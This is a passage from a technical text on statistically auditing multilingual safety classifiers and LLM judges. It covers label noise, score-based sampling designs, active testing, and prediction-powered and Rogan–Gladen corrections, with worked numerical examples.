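Human labels also contain errors. If a judge and a labeller are each right 95% of the time and err independently, they will agree on only 90.5% of items. Treating the labeller as always correct would then put the judge's error rate at 9.5%, nearly twice the true rate of 5%.

Speakers of different languages also apply the same scale differently. RTP-LX has three annotators for each locale (a language as used in a particular country). *XDecideBench* (2026) took the median of their ratings for each of 200 prompts in 37 locales and compared it with the English median for the same prompt. On the five-level toxicity scale, the two medians matched only 45.7% of the time, ranging from 23% in Slovak to 58% in Brazilian Portuguese. Annotators working in other languages gave lower toxicity ratings on average than those working in English. On the three-level self-harm scale,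 the medians matched 97.6% of the time, though this may be partly because few of the prompts involve self-harm.

Three annotators per locale are too few to tell whether the Slovak ratings reflect Slovak norms, the translations or the individual annotators. But the low match shows that copying English toxicity ratings onto translated prompts can produce labels that local speakers would reject.

Speakers of the same language can label a text differently depending on their dialect or region. Suppose a word is a serious insult in Morocco and harmless in Egypt. A panel of two Egyptians and one Moroccan will label it harmless by majority vote, and a classifier that correctly flags it for Moroccan users will be marked wrong. Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2025), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, tested five models as judges on 60 language varieties and found that the models' toxicity ratings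 were also sensitive to dialect.

When qualified speakers disagree, the auditor has to decide what the correct label means. If some of them misread the text or the policy, discussion can settle the disagreement. If they understand both and still disagree, the majority label depends on who was asked. For example, if 60% of all speakers would call a message harmful, a random panel of three will call it harmless by majority vote 35% of the time. The auditor could instead define the truth as the share of speakers who consider the message harmful, or report error rates separately by region. Each option gives a different estimand, so the auditor should choose one before seeing the classifier's results.

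### A second label or a new item

Many projects collect two or more labels per item and send disagreements to an adjudicator, usually a more senior annotator. This costs labels that could have gone to new items. For an average over items, new items are usually the better buy. With n items and m labels on each, the variance of the estimate is

σ_b² / n + σ_w² / (nm),

where σ_b² is the variation between items and σ_w² is the variation between labellers on the same item. A second label reduces only the second term, while a new item reduces both. For a fixed total of nm labels, the variance is therefore lowest with one label per item.

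The formula's assumptions fail for recall when harmful messages are rare, because new items take effort to find and labelling mistakes don't cancel out. Suppose an auditor has one label on each of 10,000 messages, of which 200 are harmful. Labellers recognise 95% of harmful messages and wrongly mark 2% of harmless ones as harmful. The classifier's true recall is 90% and its false positive rate is 5%.

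| | Messages counted as harmful | Of these, truly harmful | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label on every message | 386 | 190 | 47% |
| Second label on those 386, counting only those marked harmful twice | 184 | 180 | 88% |

With single labels, about half of the messages labelled harmful are actually harmless. The classifier correctly passes nearly all of these, but the audit counts those passes as misses. Labelling another 10,000 messages once each would leave measured recall at 47%. The 386 second labels add less than 4% to the labelling cost and remove almost all of the error. An adjudicator reading the roughly 200 messages with differing labels could also recover about ten harmful ones that the second labeller marked harmless.

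The second label helps this much only if the two people make their mistakes independently. If both misread the same slang or find the policy unclear, they will make the same mistake. The auditor should therefore choose a second labeller from a different region or background where possible. The auditor should also keep the original labels after adjudication so readers can see how often speakers disagreed.

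## How sampling theory chooses which items to label

In the last example, the auditor sampled at random, so 98% of the labelled messages were harmless. Using the classifier's scores, the auditor could find harmful messages with less labelling, since a message with a high score is more likely to be harmful. But an auditor who labels only high-scoring messages will never find the harmful ones that the classifier misses. The auditor can avoid this problem by giving every message a known, non-zero chance of selection, called its inclusion probability, and correcting for unequal chances when computing the estimate.

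### Dividing 300 labels between score bands

Suppose an auditor has 300 labels for one language and a log of 100,000 messages. The classifier's scores divide the messages into three bands.

| Band | Messages | Share harmful | Harmful messages | Labels, proportional | Labels, Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 70% | 1,400 | 6 | 45 |
| Borderline | 8,000 | 10% | 800 | 24 | 117 |
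| Low | 90,000 | 0.1% | 90 | 270 | 138 |
| All | 100,000 | 2.29% | 2,290 | 300 | 300 |

The system blocks only the flagged band, so the classifier's recall is 1,400 / 2,290, or 61%. The auditor knows the size of each band but not how many of the messages in each band are harmful.

Stratified sampling treats each band as a stratum. The auditor labels a random sample in each stratum, multiplies the share found harmful by the number of messages in the stratum, and adds up the results. If stratum h has N_h messages, n_h labels and a true harmful share p_h, the standard error of the estimated total is

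√( Σ N_h² S_h² / n_h ), where S_h = √( p_h(1 − p_h) ).

S_h is the standard deviation of the labels in the stratum. It is largest when half the messages are harmful and close to zero when nearly all of them have the same label.

Proportional allocation gives each stratum a share of the labels equal to its share of the messages. Neyman allocation assigns labels in proportion to N_h × S_h, the stratum's size times its standard deviation, which minimizes the standard error for a fixed number of labels. Here that product is 917 for the flagged band, 2,400 for the borderline band and 2,845 for the low band. The low band gets the most labels because it is so large, even though nearly all its messages are harmless.

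| Design | Standard error of the harmful total | Approximate standard error of recall |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | 864 | 19 points |
| Proportional allocation | 640 | 15 points |
| Neyman allocation | 356 | 9 points |

Simple random sampling would need about 1,770 labels to match the precision of Neyman allocation with 300.

Neyman allocation requires S_h, which the auditor has to guess or take from an earlier audit. A cautious guess raises the standard error only a little. If the auditor assumes that 1% of low-band messages are harmful when the true share is 0.1%, the low band gets 219 labels and the standard error rises from 356 to 416.

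Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested these designs in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, using real human judgements of language models' answers. In their eight comparisons on preference data, sampling without score bands gave 7% to 62% more squared error than proportional allocation over ten score bands. They recommend that a team with no earlier labels start with proportional allocation. Unequal allocation can reduce error more in a safety audit than in most of their tests, because harmful messages are rare and concentrated in small bands.

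### What 138 harmless labels leave open

Under Neyman allocation, there is an 87% chance (0.999^138) that none of the 138 messages labeled in the low band is harmful. The auditor then estimates that the band has no harmful messages, when it has 90. That error is small, but the auditor cannot tell that from the labels. By a common rule of thumb, finding no harmful messages among n labeled ones is compatible with a harmful share of up to about 3/n. The low band could therefore contain roughly 1,950 missed messages, and recall could be 34% instead of the estimated 64%.

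The usual standard error does not reflect this. When the sample from the low band contains no harmful messages, the estimate of S_h for that band is zero, so the band adds nothing to the calculated standard error, which comes out at about 261 instead of 356. In the other 13% of samples, the auditor finds at least one harmful message in the band. One such message represents 90,000 / 138, or 652, messages and lowers the estimated recall to 49%.

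Neyman allocation minimises the standard error of the total, but an auditor who mainly wants to rule out a large number of missed messages should put more labels in the low band. Lowering the upper limit on missed messages from 1,950 to 200 would take about 1,350 labels in that band, and all the labelled messages would have to be harmless.

### Weighting each label by its inclusion probability

Because Neyman allocation gives some messages a higher chance of selection than others, about 14% of the 300 labelled messages are harmful, compared with 2.29% of the log. To correct for this, the auditor weights each labelled message by 1 divided by its inclusion probability. A flagged message has a 45 in 2,000 chance of selection and so a weight of 44, while a low-band message has a weight of 652. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator adds up the weights of the messages found harmful to estimate the total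 number of harmful messages in the log. It is unbiased as long as every message has a known inclusion probability above zero.

Importance sampling uses the same weights but can give each message its own probability of being sampled, based on its score. Ideally, that probability would be proportional to what the message adds to the total, so the auditor would sample only harmful messages. Doing this requires knowing the labels, so the auditor has to predict them from the scores.

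*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines strata with importance sampling. The method gives each stratum its proportional share of labels, and within each stratum it is more likely to pick messages with informative scores. The paper simulates audits that estimate how often a model is wrong, using six datasets with known labels. The table shows efficiency relative to simple random sampling, where 2 means random sampling would need about twice as many labels for the same precision.

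| Dataset | Model's error rate | Labels | Strata only | Importance sampling only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.5% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Digits | 3.8% | 40 | – | 2.28 | 2.52 |
| Digits | 3.8% | 80 | – | 3.44 | 2.20 |
| Credit default | 18.9% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| MNIST (handwriting) | 1.0% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 18.8% | 200 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.66 |
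| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 18.8% | 750 | 1.21 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Industrial data | 0.4% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Industrial data | 0.4% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |

The gains were largest where errors were rarest, which is encouraging for safety audits. The combined method did worse than plain importance sampling in three rows, though only the gap on Digits with 80 labels is clearly larger than the simulation error. It also did worse on MNIST than an adaptive version of importance sampling that updates its probabilities as labels arrive. The adaptive version's efficiency was 10.3 with 100 labels and 12.8 with 1,400, compared with 9.0 and 9.3 for the combined method.

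Marsigli and Lopez de Haro support the combined method with two theorems. The first compares it with plain importance sampling. Fixing each stratum's share of labels removes the variation between strata, but it also prevents the use of scores to shift labels to the strata that need them most. The combined method is better if the gain outweighs the loss. The published proof is valid only when plain importance sampling already gives each stratum its proportional share on average, in which case there is no loss. The second theorem compares the combined method with ordinary stratified sampling. The combined method is better if using the scores within strata reduces the variance on average, even if it increases the variance in some of them.

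None of the six datasets contains text, and the models were mostly applied to data similar to their training data. An auditor of a low-resource language has much less reason to trust the scores.

### Scores in a language the classifier does not understand

Classifier scores are a poor guide to sampling when the classifier gives harmful items low scores. WildGuard missed about 99% of RabakBench's harmful items in Tamil. If a classifier like that gives the items it misses low scores, a sampling design based on the scores will assign few labels to low-scoring items, even though they include almost all the harmful ones.

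Confidence also becomes less informative outside English. In tests by Du and colleagues, the gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy on safety tasks was 11.6 points wider in Swahili than in English. Confidence was also less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones, scoring 89.5 in English but 85.3 in Tamil on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found unreliable confidence in two leading safety classifiers, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, even though both were among the most accurate it tested.

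To see the damage, suppose that the scores in the earlier example imply that 0.001% of low-band messages are harmful. Neyman allocation based on that figure gives the low band 24 labels. If the true share is 1%, the band contains 900 harmful messages, and 79% of the time the auditor finds none of them. The auditor can protect the estimate by mixing the score-based probabilities with uniform ones. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) gives the formula as

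inclusion probability = τ × (score-based probability) + (1 − τ) × n / N,

where n is the number of labels, N is the number of messages and τ is between 0 and 1. With τ at one half, every message keeps at least half the chance that it would have under simple random sampling.

| Design | Labels: flagged, borderline, low | Standard error if 0.001% of the low band is harmful | Standard error if 1% is |
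|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | about 6, 24, 270 | 847 | 1,001 |
| Scores only | 76, 200, 24 | 208 | 1,839 |
| Half scores, half uniform | 41, 112, 147 | 269 | 786 |

The mixed design is slightly less precise when the scores are right, but it cuts the standard error by more than half when they are wrong. Its variance is at most twice that of proportional allocation, because each band keeps at least half its proportional share of labels. This minimum limits the damage from bad scores, but if the scores contain no information, the auditor still needs as many labels as random sampling would require.

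In tests by Liu and colleagues, score-based allocation produced lower squared error than proportional allocation for 13 of 19 question-answering systems. The change in error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. The largest increase came from a band of answers with scores close to 1, which implied that nearly all of them were good. People approved only 77% of them, but score-based allocation had cut the band's labels from 25 to five. Error rose in 26 of 27 tests when the researchers made the scores artificially more confident, and fell in 20 when they made them less confident.

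In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) use the data to choose how much uniform sampling to mix with uncertainty-based sampling. They estimated a presidential candidate's approval rate from survey data, using a deliberately under-trained model. Sampling where the model was uncertain did worse than uniform sampling, while their mixture did better than either. With enough data to estimate the model's errors well, the mixture's variance is no higher than that of either design. An auditor with 50 labels in a language has far too few to estimate those errors well, so a fixed mixture is safer.

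### Dividing labels between languages

The best split of labels between languages depends on what the auditor wants to know. Suppose an auditor can check 900 harmful messages across three languages and wants to estimate recall. Language A has 80% of the speakers and an expected recall of 95%, B has 15% of the speakers and an expected recall of 80%, and C has 5% of the speakers and an expected recall of 50%. The table gives the number of labels in each language, with the margin of error in brackets.

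| Goal | Rule | A | B | C | Margin for the speaker-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | Same n | 300 (2.5 points) | 300 (4.5) | 300 (5.7) | 2.1 points |
| Smallest average squared error | n in proportion to S | 175 (3.2) | 322 (4.4) | 403 (4.9) | 2.7 |
| Smallest worst error | n in proportion to S² | 93 (4.4) | 315 (4.4) | 492 (4.4) | 3.6 |
| Best speaker-weighted average | n in proportion to speakers × S | 605 (1.7) | 208 (5.4) | 87 (10.5) | 1.7 |

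Here S is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the expected recall. Weighting by speakers gives the most precise figure for the average user, but it leaves C with a margin of error of 10.5 points. Minimising the worst error gives C more than half the labels, although C has only 5% of the speakers. An auditor checking whether any language group is poorly protected should choose a rule close to minimising the worst error. With 200 languages, weighting by speakers would leave many with almost no labels, and their estimates would depend on data from other languages.

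The auditor does not know recall in advance, and S is largest when recall is 50%. If the auditor plans for that case in every language, giving each language the same number of labels minimises the worst error.

When some labels cost more than others, an auditor who wants to minimise average squared error on a fixed budget should also divide S by the square root of the cost of a label. If a label in C costs four times as much as one in A or B, C gets half as many labels relative to A and B as it would at equal cost. An auditor who wants to minimise the worst error can't make this reduction, because C needs the same precision whatever its labels cost.

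### Labelling in stages

An adaptive design uses early labels to choose which items to label next. Suppose an auditor wants to know in which languages a classifier wrongly flags more than 5% of harmless messages, and starts with a pilot of 100 random harmless messages in each of three languages. The classifier wrongly flags none in the first language (95% interval 0% to 3.6%), six in the second (2% to 13%) and 20 in the third (13% to 29%). Only the second interval contains 5%, so the auditor labels the next batch in that language. The auditor recalculates the interval after each batch and stops when it excludes 5% or the money runs out.

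Letting early results determine how many items to label saves labels, but a plain average of the results can be biased. Suppose a classifier catches half of all harmful messages. An auditor checks one harmful message and stops if the classifier caught it, but checks a second if it did not. The measured recall is 100% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time and 0% a quarter of the time, which averages 62.5%. This is higher than the true 50% because the auditor checks a second message only after a miss, when another result can raise the measured recall but cannot lower it.

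Liu and colleagues measured this problem on their 19 question-answering systems, with 250 labels for each. The pilot used about a fifth of the labels and determined how to divide the rest between score bands. Plain averages within each band were biased by up to 1.8 points, and 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time. For every system, this design also had larger errors than one that allocated the later labels using scores alone.

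One way to remove the bias is to count the pilot items as known and estimate the rest of each band only from the later labels. This wastes much of the pilot's information, and in the researchers' tests with proportional allocation it raised squared error by about 19%. A better way is to fix the weights of the pilot and later labels before seeing any results. This was also unbiased and avoided the extra error under proportional allocation. But its intervals still contained the true value only 85% to 93% of the time, because small samples often gave standard errors that were far too low.

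Repeated checking increases the chance of error. An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value, so if the auditor calculates one for each of 20 independent batches, the chance that at least one misses is 64%. Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, recommend a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that together have a chosen probability, such as 95%, of all containing the true value. The auditor can check after every batch and stop at any point without losing this guarantee.

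A simple way to keep confidence intervals valid over repeated checks is to split the 5% risk of error between all future checks. The auditor can allow a risk of 5% / (t(t + 1)) at check t, which gives 2.5% at the first check, 0.83% at the second and 0.42% at the third. The risks never add up to more than 5%, however many checks follow. The intervals are wider as a result, with a margin of about 3.5 standard errors at the tenth check instead of 1.96. More refined methods can give narrower intervals.

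A confidence sequence keeps the interval valid when labeling stops early, but it does not remove the bias from a plain average. Merad and colleagues' version also needs enough labels in each batch for the estimate to be roughly normally distributed. A batch with one or two harmful messages in a small language does not meet that condition.

### Choosing messages one at a time

Active testing takes adaptive sampling further by updating the selection probabilities after every label. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, use a second model, called a surrogate, to predict where the tested model is likely to be wrong. At each step, the auditor picks a message at random with a probability proportional to its predicted error, labels it, records the probability and retrains the surrogate. A plain average would overstate the error rate, because the method favours difficult messages.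 The estimator therefore gives the m-th label the weight

v_m = 1 + (N − M) / (N − m) × ( 1 / ((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1 ),

where N is the number of messages, M is the total number of labels and q_m is the probability with which the auditor picked that message. If all the remaining messages were equally likely, q_m is 1 / (N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. If the message was twice as likely as that, the weight is about one half when N is much larger than M. The weights remove the bias from unequal selection, provided that the auditor fixes M in advance.

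The tested model can serve as its own surrogate, but Kossen and colleagues generally advise against it, because the surrogate could then never disagree with the model. This advice matters especially for low-resource languages. If a classifier does not recognise a Hausa threat, its scores will not lead the auditor to label it, but scores from a different classifier, or from the same one applied to an English translation, might.

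*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) points out that uniform sampling is also unbiased, so active testing is useful only if its selection rule reduces the variance. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) tries to reduce the variance further by adding easily obtained predictions to the weighted estimate and choosing the items where those predictions are likely to be wrong.

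Active statistical inference applies a similar idea to estimating any average, such as the share of harmful messages. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, start from a model's prediction f_i for every message and correct it wherever a human label y_i is available:

estimate = (1/N) Σ [ f_i + (y_i − f_i) ξ_i / π_i ],

where π_i is the inclusion probability and ξ_i is 1 if the auditor labels the message and 0 if not. Suppose the model predicts that a message is harmless, and the auditor labels it with a probability of 0.5% and finds that it is harmful. The correction adds 1 / 0.005, or 200, to the estimated number of harmful messages. With the same inclusion probability for every message, the formula becomes prediction-powered inference, which corrects machine labels with a random sample of human ones.

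Zrnic and Candès set π_i, the probability of labelling item i, in proportion to the model's uncertainty. In some of their experiments, this saved 80% or more of the labels that classical methods needed. In a simulated safety audit, Merad and colleagues used 100 expert labels from 568 conversations and a judge model that overstated the rate of risky behaviour by 13 percentage points. Sampling by the judge's uncertainty still gave confidence intervals with about the right coverage. But more than half of the conversations were risky, so the test provides little evidence about audits in which 2% of messages are harmful.

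Later methods change how the model's uncertainty guides selection. *Adaptive Stratified Active Statistical Inference* begins with a scouting phase and then sets a separate sampling rule for each stratum, which could help when a classifier is reliable in some languages but not others. *Active Measurement* (Hamilton, Lai and colleagues, 2025) improves the model with each new batch of human labels and uses importance sampling to keep the estimate unbiased.

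Active statistical inference usually decides separately whether to label each message, as if by tossing a weighted coin, so the number of labels is random. An auditor aiming for 300 labels could easily end up with 266 or 334. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the method of Li and colleagues exceeded its budget in about 48% of runs. Exceeding the budget is a serious problem if the only two available Tajik readers have agreed to a fixed number of hours.

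Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, fix the number of labels with a method from survey statistics. In principle, the auditor repeats the full set of coin tosses until it selects exactly 300 messages. This changes the inclusion probabilities, so an algorithm first adjusts the coins to produce the intended probabilities. In large samples, the estimate's variance is never higher than with a random number of labels, whatever the inclusion probabilities.

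The fixed-size method had significantly lower error than the random-size method in six of 14 experiments and significantly higher error in none. It helped most when the predictions were biased. In one test, a model trained on Californian incomes overestimated average incomes in four other states by 8% to 29%. Fixed-size sampling guided by that model still had 15% lower error than simple random sampling in every state. Moderate bias may therefore be tolerable when a model is applied to a new population, such as a new language.

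Severe bias made active sampling less accurate than simple random sampling. When the researchers shifted another model's predictions so that it put a politician's approval at 65% instead of the true 30%, active sampling had 86% higher error. The shift did not change how the model ranked respondents, so poor calibration alone was enough to cause the higher error. A classifier that ranks Hausa messages well can therefore still be a poor basis for choosing which ones to label, unless the auditor recalibrates its scores or keeps the inclusion probabilities close to uniform.

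## Correcting an automatic judge with a few human labels

An auditor with 50 human labels in a language can have a judge model label every response at little cost. The judge's labels are biased, and the human labels are too few to give a precise estimate. Combining the two can remove the bias and give a more precise estimate than the human labels alone. The gain in precision depends on how accurate the judge is in that language, which the auditor has to estimate from the same 50 labels.

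### Working back from the judge's flags

Suppose that a share θ of a model's responses in a language is unsafe. Statisticians describe the judge by its sensitivity q1, the share of unsafe responses that it flags, and its specificity q0, the share of safe responses that it passes. The judge's recall is therefore q1 and its false positive rate is 1 − q0. The share of all responses that it flags is

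p = θ q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for judge models.

Suppose 10% of the responses are unsafe, and the judge has q1 = 0.50 and q0 = 0.97 in this language. It flags half of the unsafe responses (5% of the total) and 3% of the safe ones (2.7% of the total), so it flags 7.7% of all responses. The correction gives (0.077 − 0.03) / 0.47 = 0.10, which matches the true rate of 10%.

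If the same model is equally unsafe in English, where the judge has q1 = 0.90 and q0 = 0.95, the judge flags 13.5% in English, and the raw rates make the model look almost twice as unsafe there. Lee and colleagues show that the raw rate is too high when the true rate is below (1 − q0) / (2 − q0 − q1) and too low when it is above. That threshold is 33% in English but only 5.7% in the other language, so at a true rate of 10% the raw rate is too high in English and too low in the other language.

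### Why a weak judge magnifies sampling error

The denominator, q0 + q1 − 1, is known as Youden's J. It equals the judge's recall minus its false positive rate. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags safe and unsafe responses equally often. When the true unsafe rate rises by one point, the judge's flag rate rises by only J points. The correction undoes this by dividing by J, which also magnifies the sampling errors. The variance is approximately

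[ p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)² q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² q1(1 − q1)/m1 ] / J²,

where N is the number of responses that the judge labels, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of safe and unsafe responses that people label. Dividing by J² multiplies the variance by 1.4 when J is 0.85, by 4.5 when J is 0.47 and by 25 when J is 0.2.

More judge labels shrink only the first term. The other two depend on the human labels, and m1 is small when unsafe responses are rare. A random sample of 50 responses at a 10% unsafe rate contains about five unsafe ones. In the example with J = 0.47, the corrected estimate then has a standard error of 6.8 points, even with unlimited judge labels. The share of unsafe responses among the 50 human labels has a standard error of 4.2 points, so the auditor would get a more precise estimate from the human labels alone.

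### Borrowing error rates from English

An auditor who measures q1 and q0 only in English and uses them for every language can get a worse estimate than with no correction. In the example, correcting the 7.7% flag rate with the English values gives (0.077 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 3.2%, which is further from the true 10% than the raw 7.7%. The interval around 3.2% would also be narrow, because thousands of English labels make the English error rates precise.

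In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) derives the bias from borrowed error rates. With q1 and q0 as the judge's true values and q1′, q0′ and J′ as the borrowed ones, it is

[ θ(q1 − q1′) − (1 − θ)(q0 − q0′) ] / J′.

Here the bias is (0.1 × −0.40 − 0.9 × 0.02) / 0.85, or −6.8 points. Because most responses are safe, the 2-point difference in specificity contributes almost half as much to the bias as the 40-point difference in recall. If the judge flagged fewer than 5% of responses, the English values would give a negative unsafe rate. An auditor would notice that a negative rate is wrong, but the 3.2% estimated here looks plausible.

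Fiedler tested shared error rates in simulations of two models whose true accuracy differed by 5 points. One set varied J but kept the two models' J values 0.05 apart. Even at moderate J, 95% intervals from the shared correction contained the true difference too rarely, and bias grew as J fell. Another set kept one model's J at 0.3 and raised the other's. Once the difference in J reached 0.3, the shared correction had more bias and worse coverage than the raw judge labels.

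A test on real data used MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with known answers. Two judges read the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with the final answers removed, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The table shows the estimated lead of Gemma 3 over Qwen 2.5 in biology, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
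|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | +4.8 points |
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |

The correction with shared error rates put Gemma 3 well behind when it was ahead, and its intervals excluded the true difference by a wide margin. The raw difference already had the wrong sign. This correction divides the raw difference by J, so a positive J can enlarge the difference but can't change its sign. Using each model's own error rates removed the false confidence, but J was only 0.09 for Gemma 3 with Mistral Large as judge, and the intervals were too wide to be useful.

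A shared correction can be wrong even when J appears similar for both models. In mathematics, the intervals for the difference in J included zero for both judges, but the shared correction with Mistral Large still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points (3.0 to 15.6), when it was actually 0.3 points ahead.

Fiedler varied models and subjects, so applying these results to languages is an inference. But the algebra is the same, and the judges described earlier agreed with speakers less well in some languages than in others. An auditor with 50 labels can do little to rule out the problem. If the sample contains five unsafe responses, a judge with a recall of 50% will catch at least four of them 19% of the time. The auditor could then easily mistake it for a judge that matches the English recall of 90%.

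### Correcting the average error

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating recall and specificity. The auditor takes the judge's flag rate over all the responses and adds its average error in a random sample that people have labelled:

estimate = (1/N) Σ f_i + (1/n) Σ (y_i − f_i),

where f_i is the judge's label, y_i is the human label (1 for unsafe and 0 for safe), and n is the number of human labels. Suppose people find five unsafe responses among 50. The judge flagged three of the five and one safe response, so it flagged 8% of the sample when 10% was unsafe. The auditor adds 2 points to the overall flag rate of 7.7% and reports 9.7%. The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, provided that people label a random sample of the responses in question.

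The name "prediction-powered inference" dates from 2023, but for averages the method is identical to the difference estimator, which survey statisticians have used since at least 1976. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) notes this and credits Reagan Mozer and others with recently pointing it out.

The power-tuned version, PPI++, adds a weight λ on the judge:

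estimate = ȳ + λ ( f̄_all − f̄_labelled ),

where ȳ is the unsafe rate according to the human labels and the other two terms are the judge's flag rates over all the responses and over the labelled sample. With λ = 0 the auditor ignores the judge, and with λ = 1 the formula becomes the one above. When N is much larger than n, the variance is

[ Var(y) − 2λ Cov(y, f) + λ² Var(f) ] / n.

This variance is smallest at λ = Cov(y, f) / Var(f), where it equals (1 − ρ²) Var(y) / n. Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's and the human labels. For yes-or-no labels, the best λ is the unsafe share among flagged responses minus the unsafe share among unflagged ones. In the example, this is 0.65 − 0.05 = 0.6.

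The table compares the methods' standard errors, in percentage points, assuming 50 human labels, unlimited judge labels, a true unsafe rate of 10% and an auditor who knows the best λ.

| Judge's recall and false positive rate | J | ρ | Human labels only | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | Power-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 5% | 0.85 | 0.75 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| 50% and 3% | 0.47 | 0.53 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
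| 30% and 10% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 4.2 | 22.6 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

With the weakest judge, the untuned method is worse than using the human labels alone. Power tuning prevents this by giving that judge a weight of only 0.17. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller large-sample variance than Rogan–Gladen. They also show that for yes-or-no labels, the power-tuned version reaches the lowest variance possible without further assumptions.

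Rogan–Gladen is still useful when the human labels come from a population with a different unsafe rate. Suppose the only labels in the language come from a test set in which half the responses are unsafe. The judge flags 26.5% of that set, 23.5 points below the true rate. Adding 23.5 points to the 7.7% flag rate in real traffic gives 31.2%, about three times the true rate of 10%, while Rogan–Gladen still gives 10%. Rogan–Gladen works here only if the judge is as accurate on the test set's unsafe responses as on those in traffic. If the test set's unsafe responses are more blatantly unsafe, q1 will be too high and the corrected rate too low.

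When the labels are borrowed from English, prediction-powered inference is no safer than Rogan–Gladen. In English the judge flags 3.5 percentage points too many, and subtracting 3.5 points from 7.7% gives 4.2%. Fiedler shows that removing the bias with borrowed labels requires λ = 1/J, which turns the formula into Rogan–Gladen and makes it equally sensitive to differences in the judge's accuracy.

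When given each model's own labels, the power-tuned version performed best in Fiedler's tests. Its coverage stayed near 95% throughout the simulations, and in biology it correctly put Gemma 3 ahead. However, it estimated the lead at 13 to 15 points when the true lead was 4.8, and three of its four intervals missed the true value. Because the judge was so weak, the estimates depended mainly on the third of the questions that humans had labelled, and Gemma 3 may have done unusually well on those.

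### What 50 labels are worth

Power tuning multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², so n labels with a judge give as precise an estimate as n / (1 − ρ²) labels without one. Fifty labels are equivalent to about 52 at a correlation of 0.2, 67 at 0.5 and 139 at 0.8. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) express the same result as a saving in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* An evaluator comparing two translation systems can cut the number of human labels by a fraction of about ρ² and keep the same precision, where ρ is the correlation between human and automatic score differences. The sign of the correlation does not matter, so even a judge that is usually wrong can save labels.

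The correlation also depends on how common unsafe responses are:

ρ = J √( θ(1 − θ) / ( p(1 − p) ) ).

Suppose a judge catches 80% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. If 10% of responses are unsafe, its correlation with human labels is 0.79, and 50 human labels plus the judge give as precise an estimate as 131 labels alone. If 1% are unsafe, most flags are false alarms, the correlation falls to 0.47, and the same 50 labels plus the judge are equivalent to only 64. A judge that saves many labels on a benchmark may therefore save few on real traffic if unsafe responses are rarer there.

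The pool of judge labels also has to be large. In a simulation by Merad and colleagues with a correlation of 0.9, 500 human labels combined with the judge's labels were as informative as about 1,100 human labels alone. The large-pool formula gives about 2,600, but the simulation had only 1,000 other responses with judge labels, so the judge's own flag rate was uncertain too.

Merad and colleagues built GLIDE, an open-source library that provides these estimators. In the simulated safety audit described earlier, combining 100 expert labels with the judge's labels gave estimates as precise as 143 to 157 expert labels would give alone, depending on the design. The judge's correlation with the experts was 0.59, for which the formula gives 153.

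GLIDE estimates averages, but a classifier's recall is a ratio. It is the share of all messages that are both harmful and flagged by the classifier, divided by the share that are harmful. An auditor can correct both shares with the same human labels, then divide the first by the second. The resulting estimate is still imprecise when harm is rare. If the judge missed the only harmful message among 50 labelled ones, the untuned correction for that miss adds 2 percentage points to the estimated harmful share, which may be as much as the true share.

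### When a small sample gives false confidence

The usual 95% interval assumes that the estimate is roughly normally distributed and that the sample shows how much the judge's errors vary. Both assumptions can fail in a small sample. In the running example, the judge is wrong on 7.7% of responses. With 20 human labels, there is a 20% chance that the judge and the labellers agree on all of them. The untuned method then makes no correction and estimates the variance of the errors as zero. If the judge has labelled 10,000 responses, the interval runs from 7.2% to 8.2%, far below the true 10%.

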